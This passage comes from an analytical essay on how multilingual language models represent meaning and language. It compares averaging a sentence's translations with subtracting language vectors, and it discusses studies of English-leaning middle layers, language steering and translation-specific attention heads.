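The translations may also become similar inside the model. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024; published at ICLR 2025) proposed that models map different languages, code and images into one shared space. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one brain region, the hub, combines information from regions specialised for sight, sound and other senses.

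The researchers compared the last hidden states of 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. In all four models they tested, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, mostly in the middle layers. They also gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and read its hidden states with the logit lens. Between layers 17 and 31, the English translation of the next word was more likely than the Chinese word. For example, after a Chinese phrase meaning "This paper is so hard to", the hypothesis predicts a hidden state closer to "write" than to its Chinese equivalent.

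Which language a model leans towards depends on its training:

| Model | Main training languages | Language its middle layers lean towards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | English | English |
| Baichuan-2 | Chinese | Chinese, even for English text |
| BLOOM | No dominant language | None that is clear |
| Swallow | English, then mostly Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | English and Japanese equally | Japanese or English, depending on the output |

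The last two rows come from *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). It used the same translation prompts as Wendler and colleagues, who had discovered Llama 2's lean towards English. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese when it had to write Chinese, which shares many characters with Japanese, and English when it had to write French. According to Valentini and colleagues' summary, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that models pass through an English space even when the prompt is in another language, and that models trained on less diverse data do so more.

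Leaving English out of the average doesn't solve this problem, because the pull leaves some of the English vector in every translation's vector. Centring removes only the part of this pull that is the same for every sentence, so whatever the model associates with a particular sentence's English wording remains.

Averaging even increases English's share of the residual variance. Suppose every translation's vector lies 30 percent of the way towards the English one, and the residuals of all the languages are uncorrelated with variance 3, as in the earlier example. A single translation then has a residual variance of 0.7² × 3 = 1.47 from its own language and 0.3² × 3 = 0.27 from English. Averaging six translations reduces the 1.47 to 0.25 but leaves the 0.27 unchanged, so English's share rises from 16 percent to 52 percent.

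The removal test uses English sentences and English paraphrases, so part of the drop in recall could come from removing features of English wording that the model added to its representations of the six translations.

### Could an English anchor still be neutral?

A vector can lie close to English words without being specifically English, because the logit lens can only describe a hidden state by listing tokens. Even a language-neutral concept would show up as a word in some language, and that word is likely to be English for a model that has produced "write" far more often than its Chinese equivalent. Wu and colleagues accordingly describe the shared space as "scaffolded" by the dominant language, and don't claim that the model translates everything into it.

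Their other results fit this reading. When Llama 3 processes sums written in digits, the representations in its middle layers also come close to English number words. The vectors for "5+3" and "two plus six" were more alike than those for sums with different values, so the space reflects the value as well as the wording. In BLOOM, translations had similar vectors even though no language dominated. Interventions using a model's dominant language, such as English, also had predictable effects on its output for other kinds of input. A model could use the shared space this way whether the space is neutral or English.

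Zhong and colleagues found support for both readings. As their models switched from the inner language to the output language, only a few entries of the hidden state changed, which suggests a stable meaning with a separate language label. But when they asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month in which the Japanese school year starts, the middle layers favoured answers typical of the inner language's culture, and later layers corrected them. A label alone wouldn't change the answer, so the anchor may be more than a label, but the set of questions was small and the evidence is suggestive at best.

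Models can also represent different languages similarly without a dominant language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned only one language. Rotating one model's hidden states was enough to approximate another's, so much of the common structure seems to come from language itself and the world it describes. But averaging requires the directions in the hidden states to match without a rotation. A dominant language may help them match when a single model learns several languages.

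Mitra and Kumar argue that convergence is real but the special role of English is an artefact of length. This criticism applies to similarity scores for averaged hidden states, but not to the logit lens, which reads one hidden state at a time and supplies the main evidence in Wendler's and Wu's work. Mitra and Kumar also measured convergence using only tokens with the same spelling in both languages. Many of these are probably names, numbers and punctuation, whose representations would be similar across languages even if few others were.

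A researcher could test whether the anchor carries English content by using English words with two unrelated meanings. "Spring" can be a season or a metal coil, but German, Spanish, Italian and Turkish each use different words for the two. The researcher could average the representations of the season words across these languages, then compare the result with the same average for the coil words. If the two averages were more alike than those for "autumn" and the coil, the English word would have affected averages that contained no English. Repeating the sentence experiments in BLOOM or Baichuan-2 would test the same idea on a larger scale.

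### Meaning that translation loses

Averaging can also leave out part of a sentence's meaning. Indonesian uses "kita" for a "we" that includes the listener and "kami" for one that doesn't. German, Spanish and Turkish don't make this distinction, so two Indonesian sentences that differ only in this word can have the same translations in all three languages. The averages of those translations are then identical, however clearly the model represents the difference in Indonesian. Including one language that makes the distinction would help only slightly, because averaging over six languages reduces the difference to a sixth of its strength.

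Politeness shows the opposite problem, in which translations share a feature that the English sentence lacks. "You could neatly arrange the items" doesn't indicate how formal the speaker is being, but a German translator has to choose between "du" and "Sie", and Spanish, Italian, Turkish and Chinese have similar choices. If a translation model always picks the informal version, five of the six translations share that informality, and the average keeps it at five-sixths strength.

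For idioms, what the average keeps depends on the translator. If every translation of "I have other fish to fry" uses the local idiom, the images differ between languages, such as fish in English and cats in French. They mostly cancel, and the average keeps the idea of having more important things to do. A researcher probably wants this, although the image helps make the sentence vivid. If the translations are literal, they all mention fish, and the average may keep that image instead of the idea.

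Averaging across translations may preserve the fact that a text is figurative better than it preserves any particular figurative image. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in six languages and four models. For each language, they subtracted the mean hidden state of literal image captions from that of figurative sentences. They added the resulting vector to the model's hidden states while it read a literal caption, and asked the model to continue the text. Another model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

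Vectors from one language worked in others, raising the share of figurative continuations from 12.1 to 20.4 percent across 408 comparisons. The gain was 17 percentage points for metaphor but only about 5 for irony and 1 for sarcasm. The researchers then split each language's vector into two parts: the part along the mean of the other languages' vectors, and the rest. These are the results for Qwen3-8B writing English:

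| Vector added | Continuations with the intended figure of speech |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| English vector | 21.9% |
| Mean of the other languages' vectors | 29.8% |
| English vector without the part along that mean | 8.6% |

The mean did at least as well as the language's own vector in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. The remainder did worse than the language's own vector in all 24. So much of what makes text figurative seems to be shared across the languages, and averaging would keep it.

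The common part is not very specific, however. In a test on English and Chinese, steering with the right means produced the intended figure of speech 25.3 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for means from the wrong figures of speech and 16.1 percent without steering. Much of the effect may therefore reflect a general difference between expressive writing and plain captions. That can't be the whole explanation, because metaphor vectors also worked in a small trial with pairs of sentences that had roughly the same meaning.

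Some languages also had a large language-specific part. For Bengali metaphors in Ministral 3 8B, the remainder raised the rate by 30 points, while the mean of the other languages raised it by 21. Liu and colleagues averaged over many unrelated sentences, so their study doesn't show whether averaging one idiom's translations preserves its meaning.

Averaging is likely to lose more of the meaning of irony and culture-bound words. Irony depends on shared expectations about what people would normally say, so a literal translation may lose it. "The new school year" translates easily into Japanese, but it suggests April in Japan and autumn in much of Europe. The average keeps the idea of a school year but blurs the season. At best, a translation average represents the meaning that its languages have in common, which can be much less than the meaning of the original.

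### Languages the model knows poorly

In the additive model so far, every language is equally noisy, but language models represent some languages much better than others. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier found a particularly wide gap in the OmniASR speech models. Enlarging the model from 300 million to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy from 14 to 68 percent for languages with plenty of training data, but only from 6 to 12 percent for those with little. A larger model may therefore represent the languages in an average more unevenly.

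A noisy language can do more harm than good. Suppose five languages have uncorrelated residuals with variance 3. Their average has a residual variance of 3/5 = 0.6. Adding a sixth language with variance 30 gives (15 + 30)/36 = 1.25, about twice as much as leaving it out. In general, adding one more language to K equally good ones reduces the noise only if

variance of the new language < (2 + 1/K) × variance of the others

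A sixth language helps if its variance is less than 2.2 times that of the other five. Above that, it is better to leave it out or give it less weight. If the noise is uncorrelated, the best weights are inversely proportional to each language's variance. In this example, they would give 0.59, hardly better than dropping the sixth language.

Bad translations add to the noise. Marmonier and colleagues scored about 776,000 translations from English, most by eight models and some by people, and only 47 percent met their quality threshold. The set includes translations from weak models and from deliberately random sampling. Gemma 4 31B had an average error score of 3.3 to 3.6, well below the threshold of 5 and close to the 3.0 of the first human drafts. A researcher who uses a strong model can avoid many of these errors, but an average over 54 languages can hide poor results in a few of them.

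The weights in the formula are hard to choose because no one knows the true residuals. A researcher could estimate them from how far each language's vectors lie from the average of the others. But this would favour Spanish and Italian, which may agree because they are related, and any language whose translations follow the English closely. It would give the least weight to an independent language that disagrees with the others for good reason.

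## Is it better to average translations or to subtract the language?

One way to isolate meaning is to average the representations of a sentence's translations, which share a meaning but differ in language. Another is to estimate a vector for the language and subtract it. For German, averaging the representations of thousands of unrelated German sentences largely cancels their contents and, after centring, leaves a German language vector. Subtracting this vector from the representation of any German sentence should leave mostly meaning.

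Subtracting the language takes much less work because the sentence itself needs no translation. It works well for searching multilingual text and for controlling which language a model writes in. For isolating the meaning of a single sentence, averaging translations is better in principle, provided the translations are good.

### Translation by arithmetic

In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used language averages to translate words in multilingual BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words in 104 languages. For each of 15 languages, they averaged the vectors of tokens sampled at random from sentences. To translate an English word into French, they subtracted the English average from the word's vector, added the French one, and looked for the nearest tokens in the model's vocabulary.

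Across eleven target languages, the right word came first 10.5 percent of the time and was in the top ten 46.3 percent of the time. Without the arithmetic, looking only at the tokens nearest to the English word, the figures were 3.6 and 24.4 percent. A fill-in-the-blank sentence that asked for the translation raised them to 44.9 and 70.3 percent. Gonen and colleagues concluded that the model stores most of its knowledge of translation in a non-linear way.

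I think that conclusion is too strong, because the arithmetic used only the output embeddings, a table with one fixed vector per token, while the fill-in sentence went through every layer. Hidden states in the middle layers might split into meaning and language more cleanly than the output embeddings do.

The same study trained a linear classifier to identify a token's language, removed the directions it used, and repeated this 20 times. Removing these directions from both the hidden states and the output embeddings reduced the share of English words among the model's top ten predictions for English text from 78 to 41 percent. Many of the new predictions were translations, such as the Russian and Greek words for "mother". The predictions' average similarity to the original word fell only from 0.47 to 0.44, so the removal affected language much more than meaning.

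### From one offset to a subspace

*On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* applied the subtraction to whole sentences. According to the paper, a language's mean captures the language because function words such as "the" occur in nearly every sentence and therefore dominate the mean, while content words vary and average out.

Centring each language made it easier to find a sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates. Average accuracy rose from 78 to 84 percent in multilingual BERT and from 88 to 92 percent in XLM-R, a similar model with more training data. A linear map fitted on parallel sentences reached 98 percent in multilingual BERT and over 99 percent in XLM-R, so a constant offset accounts for only part of the mismatch between languages.

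Finding a translation among unrelated sentences doesn't require a precise representation of meaning. The researchers also tried to use the similarity between a machine translation and its source sentence to predict how much editing the translation needed. With centred vectors, the correlation was below 0.04 in every model they tested.

Centring requires knowing which language each sentence is in. The method in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2022) needs this information only to compute a mean vector for each language. It then finds the directions along which these means differ and projects those directions out of every vector. In the additive model, the language vectors all lie along these directions, so the same projection works for a sentence in any of the languages. It also removes any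 meaning that varies along those directions.

They compared the two methods by searching for English translations of sentences in 36 languages (accuracy in percent):

| Model | Unchanged | Centred | Subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 37.5 | 39.6 | 44.6 |
| XLM | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.2 |
| XLM-R | 57.7 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| LaBSE | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.5 |

LaBSE gained almost nothing because its training had already aligned translations. In the other models, removing the subspace worked better than centring, perhaps because it also removes some variation between sentences. Xie and colleagues found that languages with similar syntax lie close together in this subspace, so removing it probably removes some grammatical information.

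Removing the subspace had a much smaller advantage over centring when the researchers mixed candidate answers from 11 languages in one pool. A score for how highly the right answers ranked rose from 23.4 to 44.7 with centring, and to 45.9 with the subspace removed. The main problem in a mixed pool is that text in the same language looks alike, and a constant offset accounts for most of that similarity.

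*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* suggests why such simple corrections work. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) found that XLM-R's representations of 88 languages vary along similar directions once their means coincide. In layers six to eleven, two languages' subspaces differed on average by the equivalent of a rotation of less than five degrees. Shifting hidden states from one language's mean to another's, and projecting them onto the second language's subspace, raised the share of predicted tokens in the second language's vocabulary from 10 to 47 percent. This measure only counts tokens by language, so it doesn't show whether the predictions still made sense.

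### Language survives the removal

Removing a subspace makes vectors from different languages more alike, but it doesn't remove all information about the language. Punglia and colleagues removed the ten main directions along which language means differ in four newer models. After this, a classifier trained on the original vectors identified the language only 24 to 36 percent of the time in three of the models. A new classifier trained on the vectors left after the removal was still right more than 99.7 percent of the time.

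*When Less Language is More* (2025) proposed removing language directions while a model works on a problem, to improve its reasoning in languages other than English. Punglia and colleagues tested 37 versions of this idea in Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems. The most accurate version raised accuracy from 62.8 to 65.8 percent, but the share of responses in the right language fell from 99.8 to 80.6 percent. The share of responses that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6 to 53.8 percent.

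Removing a single direction gave a combined score of 64.2 percent, slightly higher than removing nothing. The researchers chose this version using the same problems they tested it on, so the gain needs confirming. Replacing the worked examples in the prompt with English or Chinese ones often raised accuracy by a similar amount, but the model then used the requested language much less often. The model may therefore have done better because it switched to an easier language, rather than because its reasoning became independent of language.

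### Adding a language instead of removing it

A researcher can also add a language vector to push a model towards writing in that language. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* does this to reduce language confusion, in which a model answers in a language the user didn't ask for.

The method starts from FLORES-200, a collection of sentences with translations into 200 languages. At each layer, it averages the model's hidden states over all tokens of all sentences in language l, leaving out each text's start token. This gives a mean vᵢ for layer i, which we can write simply as v(l). The method then averages these means over all languages to get c, and subtracts:

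r(l) = v(l) − c

Using the same sentences in every language keeps topics out of the language vectors. If the German texts were news and the Turkish ones recipes, the Turkish vector would partly represent cooking, and adding more recipes wouldn't help.

The vector c, which the paper calls the "content vector", is an average over a whole corpus as well as over languages. In the additive model it is the overall mean, g. It is the same for a sentence about rules and a sentence about a fox, so it can't be the meaning of either. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) uses a similar average of sparse features over a parallel corpus, and describes it as an approximation of the sentences' shared meaning. That average also doesn't capture how one sentence differs from another.

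To make a model answer in the language of the prompt, ReCoVeR adds the language vector, scaled to a fixed length α, to the hidden states. If the answer should be in a different language, it adds the target language and subtracts the source:

h′ = h + α [r(target) − r(source)] / |r(target) − r(source)|

The content vector cancels here because r(target) − r(source) equals v(target) − v(source). The method's largest improvements therefore don't depend on isolating content.

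These are the results when the requested language differs from the language of the prompt, in percent:

| Model | Right language, English prompts | Right language, non-English prompts | Correct answers, non-English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.0 → 97.9 | 33.1 → 93.7 | 16.6 → 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3 → 95.2 | 58.0 → 88.1 | 27.8 → 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.8 → 94.5 | 35.7 → 76.1 | 17.9 → 27.4 |

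In the last column, an answer counts as correct only if it is in the requested language, so part of the improvement comes from fixing the language. Even so, correct answers increased much less than answers in the requested language.

A trained version, ReCoVeR+, learns a small additional correction from 4,400 translated prompts and responses. It raised Llama's share of correct answers to 40.6 percent. On a summarisation benchmark, steering increased the share of text in the right language by up to 46 percentage points for Llama and 24 for Qwen.

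The benefit is less clear when the answer should be in the language of the prompt. The untrained method lowered Gemma's rate of answering in the right language from 88.4 to 87.8 percent on one benchmark, and lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent on another. An earlier steering method had lowered Llama's accuracy on that benchmark to 52.8 percent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions in five languages changed by at most 0.4 points, but the model only had to give the chosen option, so this test can't detect damage to longer answers.

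Other comparisons also favour simple differences between means. On *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which covers 32 languages, their average steering score was 84.5 percent, compared with about 67 percent for prompting and 42.3 percent for the same operation on sparse features. But steering experiments need random vectors as a control. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), language vectors scored 65.9 on maths problems and random vectors of the same length scored 62.4, so only the 3.5-point difference is evidence that the choice of direction mattered.

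### What each method leaves behind

Subtracting the overall mean and the language vector from a sentence's vector leaves m + r, the meaning part plus the interaction residual. The residual's variance stays at σ² no matter how many texts are used to estimate the language vector. For example, if the Turkish vector for the rules sentence reflects the narrower meaning of its verb, averaging over other Turkish sentences can't correct that.

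Averaging K translations reduces the residual but can add translation errors. Suppose each translation has an independent error of variance τ², and the residuals have correlation ρ between languages. After centring, the variance of everything except the meaning part is

ρσ² + [(1 − ρ)σ² + τ²] / K

This is smaller than σ², and averaging therefore beats subtraction, only if

τ² < (K − 1)(1 − ρ)σ²

With one translation the right-hand side is zero, so replacing a sentence with a single translation never helps. With σ² = 3 and ρ = 0.3, as in the earlier example, two translations help if their error variance is below 2.1, and six help if it is below 10.5. So six translations can each be quite poor and still give a better average.

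That tolerance depends on the errors being independent. If all six translators misread the original in the same way, averaging doesn't divide the error by six, and the limit falls from 10.5 to 1.75.

For Mathewson's single words, averaging six languages could raise meaning's share from about 60 to 90 percent, as calculated earlier. But every new item requires six translations and six runs of the model, so 10,000 sentences would require 60,000 translations. A language vector requires only one fixed corpus and can then be reused. Acevedo and colleagues call adding more languages "quite costly" even for their 2,098 sentences.

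The better choice therefore depends on the task. Subtraction makes sense for a search engine, which has to process millions of documents and has much of its trouble with the constant offset between languages. For a researcher comparing English sentences with one another, subtracting the language vector does no more than ordinary centring, because the vector is the same for every sentence. Only averaging can reduce what is specific to the English wording.

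### Translating once, then reusing the result

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Steering beyond Language*. They took 1,500 sentences in 15 languages and subtracted each sentence's translation average from each of its 15 versions. This cancels the meaning part and leaves each version's language vector and residual, relative to the average of the 15. They then found the 14 directions that account for most of these differences and removed them from the hidden states of new sentences, which don't have to be translated.

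The results below are for Llama 2 7B. The first column is an average score on English tasks such as search and clustering, and the other two are scores for finding translations.

| Directions removed | English tasks | Tatoeba | FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 13.0 | 25.4 |
| Random | 46.8 | 12.2 | 24.9 |
| Differences between language means | 50.0 | 43.0 | 40.9 |
| Differences from averages of mismatched sentences | 52.3 | 43.9 | 44.3 |
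| Differences from translation averages | 54.6 | 47.9 | 49.4 |

Using language means alone produced 86 percent of the full improvement on Tatoeba and 65 percent on FLORES. Pairing the translations correctly added another four to five points over using mismatched sentences. This is good evidence that translation averages contain useful information that language means don't, but also that using language means, which needs fewer resources, provides most of the benefit for search.

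The improvement on English tasks is surprising, since all English sentences share one language vector. Lin and colleagues suggest that removing language-related variation lets meaning contribute more to similarity. Alternatively, the removed directions may contain part of the offset common to all vectors, in which case ordinary centring, which their main comparison doesn't include, might achieve some of the same gain.

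The method also can't remove all of the interaction residual, because it removes only directions that recur across many sentences. A quirk of one verb in one translation is unlikely to lie along those directions. Removing many more than 14 directions lowered the scores, probably because the additional directions also carried meaning.

### Which parts of the model do the work?

Averages and language vectors describe hidden states but don't identify the model components that produce or use them. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for attention heads responsible for two parts of translation: writing in the target language and preserving the sentence's meaning.

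They gave models five example translations followed by a new sentence, and corrupted the examples in two ways. To find language heads, they replaced the example translations with correct ones in various other languages. To find translation heads, they kept the right language but replaced the translations with unrelated sentences. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average on intact prompts and measured how much more likely the correct next token became.

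In Gemma 3 12B, only five to ten heads, fewer than 1 percent, had a marked effect, and they were largely the same for all 20 translation directions. The two groups were mostly separate. Of the heads that ranked in the top 5 percent for at least one task, 13 percent did so for both.

The researchers tested the heads by adding their average outputs to the model's hidden states while it read a sentence with no instruction to translate. With about 1 percent of the heads from each group, the model translated about as well as it did with explicit instructions. With heads from only one group, it translated poorly.

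Disabling the heads had different effects depending on the direction:

- When the model translated from English, disabling 1 percent of the language heads made it mix several languages in one sentence. Disabling translation heads caused a more gradual decline.
- When it translated into English, disabling translation heads did the most damage. The model still wrote in English without its language heads, presumably because English is its default.

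Disabling the same number of random heads did much less harm, so the effects don't come from general damage to the model.

The averaged outputs of translation heads for one language pair could also replace those for another with little loss, except for pairs involving Wolof, which the model handles poorly. For the most important translation head, the vectors for different pairs mostly had cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.9 with one another, but about zero with the head's average output on ordinary web text.

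Each of these vectors is an average over many prompts about different things, like ReCoVeR's content vector, so it doesn't contain the meaning of any particular sentence. Lasnier and colleagues describe their work as disentangling meaning from language, but the vectors seem to work more like an instruction to write something equivalent to the source, while the sentence's content comes from elsewhere in the model. Without its translation heads, the model often repeated the source sentence, which fits this reading because it still had access to the content but no longer translated it.

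Individual neurons can also affect how closely languages align. In *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity predicts that a text is in a given language. They fixed the best predictors of Spanish (100 neurons in Bloom-7b, and 2,000 each in Aya-8b and PolyLM-13b) at their average activity on Spanish text, regardless of the input language.

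This made all the languages more similar to one another, not just to Spanish. Across interventions for five target languages, the average cosine distance between languages fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in Aya and from 0.72 to 0.17 in Bloom. Some of this drop is expected, since forcing many neurons to the same values can give every vector a common offset. Retrieval is better evidence. With Spanish queries, accuracy in finding translations rose by a median of 32 percent in Aya and 14 percent in Bloom, but only 0.5 percent in PolyLM. Fixing random neurons mostly had no effect or made retrieval worse.

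The models found paraphrases within a language about as well as before, so the intervention didn't destroy the distinctions between sentences, but it made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Sundar and colleagues studied only this intervention, so it isn't clear that controlling neurons aligns languages better than subtracting their means, which leaves the model unchanged.

Experiments on a model's components, such as disabling an attention head, can show which parts of the model a task depends on. Successfully inserting a translation average into the model shows only that later layers can use the vector. But disabling a head doesn't reveal what a sentence's hidden state contains, and setting the head's output to zero may push the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

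The two methods would be more informative together. A researcher could disable the translation heads and check whether the source sentence's hidden states still resemble the average across its translations. If they did, but the model could no longer translate, the heads would be retrieving or using the meaning rather than building it.
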